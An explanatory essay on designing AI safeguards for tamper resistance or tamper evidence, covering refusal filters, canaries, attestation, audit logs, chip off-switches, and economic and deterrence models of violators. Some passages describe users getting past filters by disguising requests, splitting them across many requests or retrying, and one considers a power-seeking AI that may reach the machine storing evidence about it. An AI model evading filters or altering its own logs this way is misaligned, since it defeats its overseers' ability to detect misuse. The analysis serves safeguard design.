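# Tamper Evidence and Tamper Resistance in AI Safeguards

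## What tamper resistance and tamper evidence mean for AI safeguards

AI safeguards are the technical measures and procedures that enforce rules on the use of AI systems and the chips they run on. Engineers can design them for tamper resistance or tamper evidence. Tamper resistance means making a violation too expensive for some or all of the people who might attempt it. Tamper evidence means leaving the violation possible but ensuring that an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply. Both terms come from the protection of physical things such as cipher machines and bank equipment. Researchers now use them for AI chips, and the distinction also fits the software of language models.

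Suppose a developer has a rule that its chatbot must not help anyone break into other people's computers. The developer can make the model refuse every such request, but this also blocks security professionals who look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them. Alternatively, the developer can verify users' identities, let the model answer, and keep a record that can be traced to a named person if the answer is later used in an attack. This lets the professionals get help, but a criminal who passes the identity check also gets the answer before anyone reads the log.

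In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under both kinds of arrangement. The public version, Claude Fable 5, used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answered instead. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same model, named Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic required all traffic to both versions to be kept for 30 days, so the public version had a record of its traffic as well as filters.

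OpenAI has a similar pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, that gives people stronger cybersecurity capabilities on the basis of identity and trust. IT Brief New Zealand reported that individual members had until 1 September 2026 to turn on a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret tied to a physical device, or go back to ordinary access. The requirement also makes sense for tamper evidence, since a log entry under someone's name is weak evidence of who acted if other people can log in as that person.

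### The tamper terms

The vocabulary is older than AI. In the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, the security engineer Ross Anderson traces the practice to protecting cryptographic keys, the secrets that unlock coded messages. Navies weighted their codebooks so that a crew facing capture could sink them. Surprise attacks defeated that precaution, so designers built cipher machines that erased their key settings when anyone opened the case. Theft by insiders was a separate problem. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years.

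After that case, engineers wanted to make stolen keys worthless. Anderson describes two ways to do this: keep the key in a device that makes it hard to extract, or in one that makes extraction obvious. Paper keys, for example, once travelled in "tattle-tale containers" that showed whether someone had got at them. Tamper evidence works well for keys because the owner can stop using a key that has been compromised. Much of the harm from AI can't be prevented this way, because a user who has read a dangerous answer still has the information after the developer finds out.

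For AI hardware, the most useful definitions are those of O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. In slightly simplified form they run:

- Tamper-proof: tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant violator.
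- Tamper-resistant: tampering costs more than some violators can pay, but not all of them.
- Tamper-evident: tampering remains possible, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that it has happened.
- Tamper-responsive: the device reacts to tampering that it detects, for instance by deleting its keys. (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent".)

Tamper-proof and tamper-resistant systems differ only in how many attackers find tampering too difficult or expensive, so the goal of tamper resistance covers both. That difficulty and expense also change over time. In 1991, IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and designers built security modules to resist one class or another. Anderson calls the scheme dated because clever outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have. A chip that resists tampering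 when it leaves the factory may not still do so throughout the ten years someone owns it.

Tamper response works without a human inspector, so a device must detect tampering automatically and can respond by mistake. Anderson notes that a module that destroys its secrets when frozen cannot travel reliably by air, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and that some modules he and his colleagues bought online did not work when they arrived. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of AI chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) still calls for both detection and response on the accelerators (specialised AI chips) that handle protected model weights, because a chip has to hold the data unencrypted while it computes. The response may include erasing sensitive data.

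### Four mechanisms

A refusal mechanism makes a model decline, or fail, to give prohibited help. Developers build one by training the model to decline, placing filters around it, or removing dangerous knowledge from it. The goal is tamper resistance, which so far is only partial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high.

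A canary is a planted marker or decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. It provides evidence of tampering but does not prevent it. One example is a fake password on a server. Another is a unique string of characters in a set of test questions. If a model outputs that string, it suggests that the test leaked into the model's training data.

Attestation is a device's signed statement of its hardware and the software it is running, which a remote party can check. It mainly provides tamper evidence, because altered software should produce a different statement or none. It can also support tamper resistance if another computer withholds something the device needs, such as a licence to keep running, until it has verified the statement.

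An audit trail is a record of what a system did, built so that later changes to it can be detected. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for recording AI-assisted work, offers "tamper-evidence, not tamper-resistance". It also assumes that the entries were true when the system made them.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much these mechanisms can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The server operator can store requests, add filters quickly or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can download, alter and run them without the developer's knowledge.

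The most important alteration is fine-tuning, a round of extra training on new examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observes that fine-tuning adapts a model to malicious purposes as easily as to useful ones, often with small amounts of data. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models through an interface, where the developer can examine the examples and test the result. Nobody can make these checks when a user fine-tunes a model on a private machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody can recall or patch open weights after release, and that users can strip or forge the data that shows where a copy came from.

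Open weights therefore weaken both tamper resistance and tamper evidence, though not equally. Some resistance may survive in the weights. Reuel and colleagues list methods that try to make harmful fine-tuning prohibitively expensive, but say researchers have not yet established how robust these methods are. Most tamper evidence is lost, because there is no log and no operator to read one. An investigator may still recognise a canary in the model's output or work backwards from the harm.

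The boundary between open-weight and hosted models is less firm than the names suggest. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model to customers can monitor them as closely as any developer could. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run it as freely as if the developer had published them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of chips with built-in compliance checks, treats theft as a separate problem from rule-breaking by the chips' owner, because a thief may need to compromise only one device, while an owner who wants to escape a limit on computing may have to modify thousands.

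### Violators and their inspectors

A violator is anyone who commits or attempts a violation. Security engineers usually say "adversary", which sounds more hostile than they intend. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the adversary may simply be a company trying to evade regulations. At least five kinds of violator matter for AI. Each calls for a different inspector, because an inspector must be able to see the violation without relying on the violator's goodwill.

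When outsiders use a hosted model, the developer is the inspector. It owns the servers, and users have no access to the logs. But the logs are hard to interpret, because a patient user can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic cites such attacks as one reason it keeps 30 days of traffic.

By default, no one inspects the changes a person makes to downloaded weights. The platform where the model's outputs appear, or the police, may investigate later, but they will have no record of how the model came to produce those outputs.

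When the violator is the company that trains the model, or the operator of the data centre, the developer's own logs are no longer independent evidence. A regulator or outside auditor has to do the checking instead, and at first sees only what the company shows them. Petrie and Aarne expect a company in this position to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper with so few chips that it can report them as lost. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. The case shows that a firm can keep a fairly large group quiet for a while, though the secret eventually came out.

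A state is its own regulator, so the inspector has to come from another state or an international body. Petrie and Aarne think a covert state effort could involve hundreds of specialists. The state may also have helped design or manufacture the chips being inspected, and could have planted subtle weaknesses in them. Ansari considers this kind of compromise a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden flaw can affect a whole production run.

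The AI system itself may also be the violator. O'Gara and colleagues mention that developers might accidentally build agents that seek power. The developer is again the inspector, helped by other software, but here the system being inspected produces much of the evidence and may have access to the machine that stores it. Developers can also inspect a system before release. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 tested for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and found a low level of it. Such a test gives some information about a model's tendencies, but it cannot replace a record of what the model does in use.

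### Three adversarial settings

The CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings by how much the violator will spend and how much it minds being discovered. Knowing who the violator is does not settle either question.

In a minimally adversarial setting, violators put little effort into getting round a safeguard and are very keen to avoid discovery. For example, a firm might rent chips from a cloud provider and prefer not to report a large training run to the regulator. The provider's billing records already show the type of chip, the hours of use and the power draw, as Ansari explains, and the firm cannot edit them. Tamper evidence is the natural choice because most of the evidence already exists and the firm has much to lose. Hardening the chips against lasers and microscopes would add nothing, since the firm never touches the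 chips. This approach is weaker if the firm splits the run among several providers, because each provider's records cover only its own customers.

In a covertly adversarial setting, violators will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. One example is a state that has signed a treaty limiting AI training and wants to keep the benefits of membership. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that even in the worst case, members of an agreement want to keep violations secret, so inspectors need not make every secret computation impossible. The argument rests on a formal model of a covert adversary who weighs the chance and consequences of getting caught against the gain.

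A hypothetical example shows why tamper evidence can be enough here. Suppose a state alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and every altered chip shows signs of tampering. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. They need to find only one of the many altered chips the state would need to train a large model in secret. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for this sort of verification, and CNAS says it could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. The calculation does not hold if the state chooses which chips the inspectors see, or can restore an altered chip so that no signs of tampering remain.

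In an openly adversarial setting, violators are willing to spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered. The same state might renounce the treaty, expel the inspectors and have its engineers work on the chips. The other parties would then learn nothing new from a broken seal, because the state would already have announced its withdrawal. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can get around its controls. A chatbot's developer faces the same difficulty with a user who wants help with a biological weapon and doesn't care who finds out afterwards. The only useful safeguard against that user is a refusal they can't get around.

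It is uncertain how well tamper resistance can work against an openly defiant state. Ansari thinks that state laboratories can defeat the protections on a single chip, but that editing thousands one by one is economically implausible, even for them. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. A state that no longer has to hide could assign thousands of experts to turn a successful attack into a routine process. Whether this is worthwhile would depend on the success rate, the equipment and the time each chip takes. Ansari recommends making circumvention cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and settling for making tampering detectable when states do it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. That standard suits a treaty member that attacks its own chips in secret, but it does not constrain a state that has left the treaty.

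## The case for making violations impossible

People who put prevention first have the openly adversarial setting in mind, where a violator doesn't care who finds out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can undo some harms. A released pathogen keeps spreading after the authorities learn where it came from.
2. Nobody can punish some of the people who might cause these harms. They may be anonymous, live where no court can reach them, own too little to pay for the damage, or not care about the penalty.
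3. Evidence of a violation reduces harm only if it lets someone stop the violation in time, repair the damage, or scare off violators with the prospect of a penalty.
4. Evidence therefore does little against a permanent harm by a person nobody can punish, unless it arrives early. Otherwise only a barrier protects the victims.

Much depends on how often evidence arrives before the harm is done. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still has to find materials and do laboratory work, and an investigator who reads the log before they finish might stop them. The first two premises also describe only a small minority of users. A developer usually can't tell which requests come from that minority, so a barrier meant for them hinders everyone. Economists who study accident law have worked out when a precaution is worth the burden it imposes.

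### Shavell's conditions for acting before the harm

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while safety regulation requires them to meet a standard before they may carry on the activity. According to the paper, the better choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay in full, whether they would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

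The mathematics is in a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Someone spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h. But the person has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q, so the cost that he or she tries to minimise is

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

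Suppose a person with $100,000 could do $1 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of being sued. That person's expected loss is only $50,000, one twenty-thousandth of the harm. Courts can raise damages to make up for the violators who escape, but this doesn't help once the damages exceed what the violator owns.

Regulation avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone's fear of paying. But the regulator doesn't know how much harm each person might do, so it sets a single standard for the average risk. Low-risk people then take more care than is worthwhile, and high-risk people take too little. Shavell proves that regulation is still better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if everyone poses a similar risk. Liability alone is best when victims always sue and violators can always pay. Between these extremes, it is best to use both, and the standard can be laxer than under regulation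 alone because the threat of a suit leads riskier people to exceed it. When q or y is very low, adding liability to regulation gains nothing.

Two of the four conditions clearly favour a barrier against biological misuse. No individual could pay for an epidemic, and a court might never trace one to its source. Shavell argues that some people who harm health or the environment are never sued, partly because such harms can be hard to trace or widely dispersed. A suit is even less likely when the violator runs an open-weight model on a private machine, although barriers are also hardest to maintain in that case.

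Whether it is better to prevent violations or punish them depends partly on who knows more, the developer or the user. A security engineer knows whether the server under test belongs to an employer or a stranger, while the chatbot's developer sees only the text of the request. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that a state that can't tell which gun owners will threaten people may do better to punish brandishing than to ban carrying. By this reasoning, a developer that can't tell defenders from criminals should answer both and help the authorities pursue the criminals. Trusted-access schemes like those of Anthropic and OpenAI address this problem by giving the developer some information about each user, so it can stop applying one standard to all of them. But the threat of a penalty won't make people careful about a danger they are unaware of.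 Shavell's example is an insecticide that the state knows causes cancer but its users don't. A developer that has tested its model's skill in biology may likewise understand the danger of an answer better than the student who asks for it.

The expense and burden of each system also depend on the subject. Shavell contrasts a fence around a reservoir, which is cheaper than guards who catch polluters, with a police officer in every car, which would cost far more than fining bad drivers. A misuse filter checks every request, much as the officer would watch every driver, but software does this cheaply. Most of the burden falls on legitimate users whom the filter turns away. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, so a strict filter on that subject turns away few legitimate users. It turns away many more in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals ask the same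 questions.

Shavell's results apply only partly to AI. His model assumes that everyone meets the regulatory standard, whereas some users get past refusal mechanisms. The choice is often between an imperfect barrier and a weak threat of penalties, and the case for the barrier weakens as more users get past it. The law can also penalise someone other than the user. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists vicarious liability among the remedies for people who can't pay, which means holding responsible a party that has some control over them. An AI developer is easy to find and far richer than most of its users, so the threat of penalties after harm occurs could push it to build barriers beforehand.

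Even a large developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that liability is not enough by itself and wants regulation as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the incentives are misaligned. Shavell's model supports the same combination when liability gives people some reason to take care, but too little.

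### Denial and punishment

Cold War strategists faced a military version of this choice. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to bring deterrence and defence into a single theory, distinguished two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing enemies that an attack will fail, and deterrence by punishment means convincing them that they will suffer for it afterwards. For NATO, denial meant having enough troops to hold territory in Europe, and punishment meant American nuclear weapons. Among AI safeguards, refusal mechanisms and locked chips work by denial. Canaries and audit trails work by punishment, because they deter only if somebody acts on the evidence.

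Threats to punish a violation are harder to believe than measures that block it. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws on a 1959 monograph by Snyder to compare deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens greater damage than denial, but the damage is hard to estimate and the defender is generally unlikely to inflict it. An enemy facing denial can be fairly sure of meeting resistance. Nuclear threats lacked credibility because retaliation would invite more retaliation. With AI safeguards, a user may doubt that anyone reads the logs, and a state may doubt that its treaty partners would start a crisis over a few hundred altered chips.

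Yamashita also gives a rough formula, due to the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed if the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B,

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost of attacking, R is the damage the aggressor expects to suffer, and B is the gain from the attack. If p is read as the chance that a safeguard defeats an attempt, the formula shows how hard it is to deter someone who is indifferent to discovery. For that person R is zero. If success is worth 99 times the cost of trying, deterrence requires p to be above 99%.

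A barrier can stop people it doesn't deter. Snyder distinguishes deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A refusal that holds works as defence because it keeps the answer from a fanatic whom nothing would deter from asking, which a log alone can't do. This is the main reason to prefer prevention against open adversaries, though it depends on how easily they can try again. If a filter stops nine attempts in ten and each attempt is independent, a person who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

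Snyder accepted that the line between denial and punishment isn't perfectly sharp. A chip that permanently disables itself when someone opens it both denies and punishes, because the violator can't use it and loses an expensive piece of equipment.

### Who asks for barriers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide the problem by type of violator. They expect states to deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For terrorists, they want to limit capabilities by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and giving AI companies incentives to detect and prevent malicious use. Their precedent is DNA suppliers, which screen orders and refuse to make known pathogens. This division fits the second premise of the argument for prevention, since a state has data centres that a rival can damage, while a terrorist group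 may have nothing comparable to lose. They regard training models to refuse harmful requests as a well-defined technical task that solves only part of the problem, and count checking customers' identities and coordinating between countries among the harder, open-ended tasks.

Researchers who work on tamper-resistant training want to build the barrier into the weights, so that harmful fine-tuning would take too many resources to be practical. The barrier would remain even in downloaded copies that everyone had lost track of, though its robustness is still unproven.

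*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the barrier in the chip, by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, only while it has a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with each operation until the block stops working. Petrie prefers expiring licences to a remote "off" command because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

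This design is aimed at violators whom evidence wouldn't restrain. Petrie's main case is a non-state group running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The more ambitious case is a state that does so openly. The violator would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. The weakest point may then be outside the chip. Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. The blocks have to be part of the chip's original design, so the scheme doesn't cover chips already in use.

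Anthropic acted on the prevention-first view even though doing so delayed some launches. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models require. Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports was meant to improve security and alignment.

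Anthropic already kept 30 days of traffic for the models it released in June. It could have released the new models with the existing classifiers and used such records to find people who got past the classifiers. Instead it waited, which suggests that it doesn't regard records as a substitute for working filters when anyone can sign up. Amodei wants the law to take a similar approach. Ortutay reports that he has called for blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

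### Why evidence depends on resistance

The best technical argument for tamper resistance is that tamper evidence depends on it. If anyone can buy a copy of the seal on a chip's case, an inspector learns nothing from finding the seal intact, because a violator would have replaced a broken one. An intact seal is informative only to the extent that a violator would have had trouble producing one. No number of random checks on a state's chips will help if the state can forge the seals.

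Digital evidence has the same weakness. A chip can attest to the software it is running by signing a statement with a secret key, but an owner who extracts the key can sign the same statement while running different software. An operator who can rewrite both a log and the data used to check it can make any history look genuine. In both cases, some part of the system has to resist tampering by the person under inspection.

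Supporters of tamper evidence can accept this and reply that the part that needs protecting is small. Protecting a seal, a key or a signing circuit is easier than protecting everything a data centre does. By Petrie's figures, one security block needs about 40,000 transistors, while an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the chip. Engineers can examine a circuit that small far more thoroughly than a whole accelerator.

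The comparison makes tamper evidence look somewhat better than it is, because Petrie's main design only checks signatures and so has no secret to steal. A chip that attests needs a secret to make signatures, and a single stolen key may be enough to forge them. For designs that do store secrets, Petrie proposes giving each block a different one, so that a violator would have to extract many.

A small core also can't help decide what a chatbot should refuse. A circuit can check whether a licence is valid, but no comparably simple test identifies a harmful request, so the safeguard has to interpret whatever people write. A small core is better suited to protecting seals, keys and logs, although it will sign a false log entry just as it would a true one.

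## The case for making violations detectable

People who favor tamper evidence over tamper resistance usually accept that some barriers are necessary, but think it is a mistake to depend on them. They argue that a perfect barrier is too expensive or unavailable, that most violators have something to lose, and that good monitoring can reveal attacks nobody foresaw. The argument developed in computer security, where engineers have had decades to learn how barriers fail.

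### Locks, alarms and the fear of jail

The computer scientist Butler Lampson (2009) gives two reasons why most computers are insecure. The first is that software has bugs, and even good software depends on somebody setting up the accounts and permissions correctly. The second is that security gets in the way of work, and its main burden is the time users spend typing passwords, responding to warnings and finding workarounds. In *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) describes how this weakens access control. Its purpose is to deny access, which stops people from doing their jobs, so they loosen it, usually too far, and don't notice the mistake until something goes badly wrong. AI developers face similar pressure, because customers complain when their legitimate requests are refused, but criminals don't complain when they get harmful answers.

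Lampson would rely on accountability instead. In his view, burglars stay out of most houses because even a small chance of jail makes burglary not worth the risk, rather than because of the lock. Likewise, a computer could accept risky input only from people who can be punished, whether by a fine, dismissal, expulsion from a community or jail. It could then allow broad access, as long as an audit log shows who did what. Often it is enough to undo the damage, which he calls the financial system's main security tool. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer without knowing who made it.

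He suggests using a separate machine for dealings with strangers, one that holds nothing valuable and that its owner can reset after an attack. Trusted-access schemes for AI similarly separate identified people from everybody else, although a developer can't reset what a user has learned.

In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (1998) reports that his firm, which had experience breaking commercial products, rarely saw tamper-resistance techniques that worked. It had not yet found a security token, a small device that stores secret keys, whose keys it couldn't extract by measuring side effects such as power consumption. One of the firm's design principles was that every system will eventually be attacked successfully, probably in an unexpected way. A good system should therefore detect attacks, limit the damage, recover, and produce evidence that would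 convince a judge and jury. In *A Personal Message from the Author*, Schneier writes that he changed his mind in April 1999, when he concluded that detection and response matter as much as prevention.

*Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space* (Schneier, 2001) uses safes to show why protection needs detection. A safe is rated by how long it would resist a professional with particular tools, and a 60-minute safe is worthless if no alarm sounds and no guard arrives within the hour. Alarms also work against methods the owner never thought of, since enough motion sensors will detect a burglar whether he picked the lock or came through the roof. Schneier's example from computing is an intrusion at Microsoft in 2000. Administrators noticed someone creating twenty new accounts on a server before they knew how the intruder had got in, which they then worked out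 from the audit logs. But the intruder had entered weeks earlier and might already have read some of the company's source code, which no later response could undo.

An alarm has this advantage only if it responds to something the violator can't avoid doing. A burglar has to move around the house, and a secret training run has to draw electricity. But a chatbot user can disguise a request for malware, and if a filter fails to recognise it, a monitor that searches the logs for the same warning signs will probably miss it too. The monitor does better if it looks for something else, such as a pattern across many requests or accounts.

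Schneier had a commercial interest in detection, since his company sold network monitoring. He also told the senators that victims never discover most internet crimes and that most of those that become public never lead to an arrest. Lampson concedes that offenders online are hard to find, which is why he wants to deal only with people who have made themselves accountable. His 2015 slides list intrusion detection among the ideas that failed, by which he roughly means that few people adopted them. Relying on detection was therefore a proposal for how computer security should work, and detection's record on the internet at the time was poor.

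### When cheating doesn't pay

Lampson's burglar weighs the gain from a theft against the chance of jail. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, applies this reasoning to crime in general. People commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by using their time some other way. The expected utility of an offence is

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y),

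where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. An offender who is convicted pays f but still has Y.

A simpler version is enough to compare safeguards. Suppose a violator cares only about the average outcome and would get nothing by behaving honestly. The violation brings a gain G, inspectors detect it with probability e, and detection always leads to a penalty P. If the violator keeps the gain even after detection, the expected payoff is G − eP. Cheating doesn't pay when

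e > G/P.

If the inspectors can take the gain back, the violator enjoys it only when they miss the violation. The expected payoff is then (1 − e)G − eP, and cheating doesn't pay when

e > G/(G + P).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the detection probability must exceed 0.10 to deter a violation if the violator forfeits the gain when caught, and 0.11 if the violator keeps it. Forfeiture hardly matters because the penalty is so much larger than the gain. A cloud customer is in roughly this position if it could save a little by hiding a training run but would lose its licence to operate if a regulator found out. Even a fairly weak inspection system should deter it.

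If a violation brings a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, whether detection can deter it depends on whether the violator forfeits the gain when caught. With forfeiture, a detection probability above 0.67 is enough. Without it, no probability is high enough, because even a violator certain to be caught would come out ahead by 5.

The second result is more troubling for AI, because many of the gains are knowledge. Nobody can make a person forget the design of a weapon. A state that trains a model in secret may have to delete it, but its engineers will remember how they built it. For gains like these, better inspection can't make up for a penalty smaller than the gain. The threat of a penalty also fails to deter people nobody can punish, because their P is low whatever the legal penalty. Where inspectors can take the gain back, some detection probability below 1 is always enough to deter violations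 in principle, even with a small penalty. This is a reason to design rules so that violators have something to forfeit, such as the chips they used.

Becker also points out that if offenders care only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the product of the probability and severity of punishment, so an authority can save money by catching few people and punishing them severely. If violators who are caught lose a gain of 1 and pay a penalty of 999, a detection probability of about 0.001 is enough to deter them. But few violators can pay a penalty a thousand times their gain. Becker also cites early estimates for seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a greater effect than the severity of punishment.

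Long projects are harder to hide than short ones. Suppose a violation takes eleven steps, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery. The chance that inspectors notice at least one is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%, which is just enough to deter a violator who, if caught, would forfeit a gain of 10 and pay a penalty of 5. Repeated attempts, which help someone trying to get past a filter, therefore hurt someone who has to stay hidden. The calculation fails if the violator gets the full benefit at an early step, or if whatever hides one step hides them all.

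Neither threshold includes the harm to victims. A policy that deters 99 of every 100 potential violators is excellent against shoplifting, which Schneier notes most grocery stores accept as a cost of doing business, but it may be disastrous when the harm is an epidemic. Becker's full model includes the harm, and its optimal level of enforcement minimises the combined cost of offences, policing and punishment. That level usually leaves some offences undeterred. The evidence-first view is most persuasive where society can tolerate the remaining offences.

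### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a formal definition of security that takes the fear of being caught into account. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study protocols that let people who distrust one another compute a result from their combined data without revealing the data. Two firms might use one to learn how many customers they share. Some older protocols were fast but assumed that everyone would follow the instructions. Others stayed secure whatever the participants did, but few were efficient enough for practical use. A covert adversary falls between these two assumptions, because it is willing to cheat but afraid of being caught.

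The strength of the protection is a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. Whenever a participant cheats successfully, the honest participants have at least a probability ε of finding out, so ε is a guaranteed minimum for the detection probability e. The factor has to be relative to how often someone cheats, because a person who cheats in 1% of runs can't be caught in half of all runs. With ε = 1/2, a protocol will expose at least half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Cheating remains possible, and the cheater may learn the other side's secrets.

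Aumann and Lindell require the protocol itself to detect cheating and identify the cheater to the honest participants. It must almost never accuse an honest participant, because otherwise a real cheater could dismiss an accusation as a technical fault. They had first considered defining a covert adversary as someone whose messages look the same as an honest person's, and leaving the participants to spot any difference. They rejected this because a test that distinguishes the messages may exist without anyone having an efficient way to run it. The participants would also have to analyse all the traffic, and if the protocol specified how, a cheater could study the test and avoid it.

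The central step is a random check. One participant, the builder, encrypts the calculation as a garbled circuit for the other to run. A dishonest builder could encrypt a different calculation, so the builder has to send two circuits. The other participant opens one at random to check that it is correct, then runs the unopened one. The builder doesn't know which one will be opened, so sending one bad circuit carries a 1/2 chance of discovery. If the builder sends ten circuits and the other participant opens nine, the chance rises to 9/10.

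The simplest version takes only about twice the work and twice the communication of a protocol that trusts everyone. In the journal version, Aumann and Lindell (2010) also split each piece of input into several random shares. With k circuits and m shares, the deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With three circuits and three shares, the probability of detecting cheating is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 9/10. The paper compares this protocol with an earlier one that was secure against participants who would do anything. Communication in the earlier protocol grew with a security parameter that had to be at least 680, while communication in the new one grew with the number of circuits.

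Under the Becker condition, and leaving the shares aside, two circuits are more than enough to deter a violator who requires a detection probability above 0.10. The violator with a threshold of 0.67 requires four, because three give exactly 2/3. A detection probability of 99% would take a hundred. Moderate deterrence takes far fewer circuits than near-certain detection, so a designer who knows that violators have much to lose can save a great deal of work.

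Aumann and Lindell's definitions also differ in what a cheater can learn before being caught. Under the middle definition, a participant who is caught may still have seen the other side's data, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting captured bank robbers keep the money. Under the strongest, a participant who is caught learns nothing, so ε needs to exceed only G/(G + P), while the middle definition may require it to exceed G/P.

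Random inspections of AI chips work for the same reason, because the owner must decide which chips to alter before learning which ones inspectors will open. The cryptographic guarantee doesn't apply to them, though, since an inspector may misjudge a physical seal in a way that a computer checking a circuit won't.

### Proof that convinces other people

A victim who discovers cheating may still be unable to prove it. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi imagine a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating in a covert protocol. The company can claim that the citizen made up the record of their exchange, and an outsider can't tell who is lying. The company's reputation then suffers only with that citizen, which may not be much of a penalty.

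Their solution is public verifiability. When an honest participant detects cheating, the protocol produces a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an innocent person. Signing every message is not enough, because a cheater who sees that a check is about to expose a false answer can stop responding, leaving the victim with no proof. So the participant being checked has to supply signed answers to every possible check before learning which one the examiner chose. A treaty has a similar problem if a state can turn inspectors away once it hears which building they want to visit.

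The certificate must also not reveal the victim's private data, because otherwise some victims would keep quiet. Governments that discover a treaty violation through secret intelligence may face the same problem, since publishing the proof could expose how they got it.

Publicity lowers the detection probability that deterrence requires. In Asharov and Orlandi's model, honesty is the better choice when

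ε > (U_c − U_h)/(U_c − U_f),

where U_c is the value of cheating successfully, U_h the value of honesty and U_f the value of being caught. Setting U_h to zero, U_c to G and U_f to −P gives G/(G + P) again. Suppose that cheating is worth 1 and that losing one victim's trust costs 1. The detection probability has to exceed 0.50. If a public certificate raises the cost to 9, it has to exceed only 0.10. The addition needn't be expensive, and Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, describe a protocol that adds it at very little cost.

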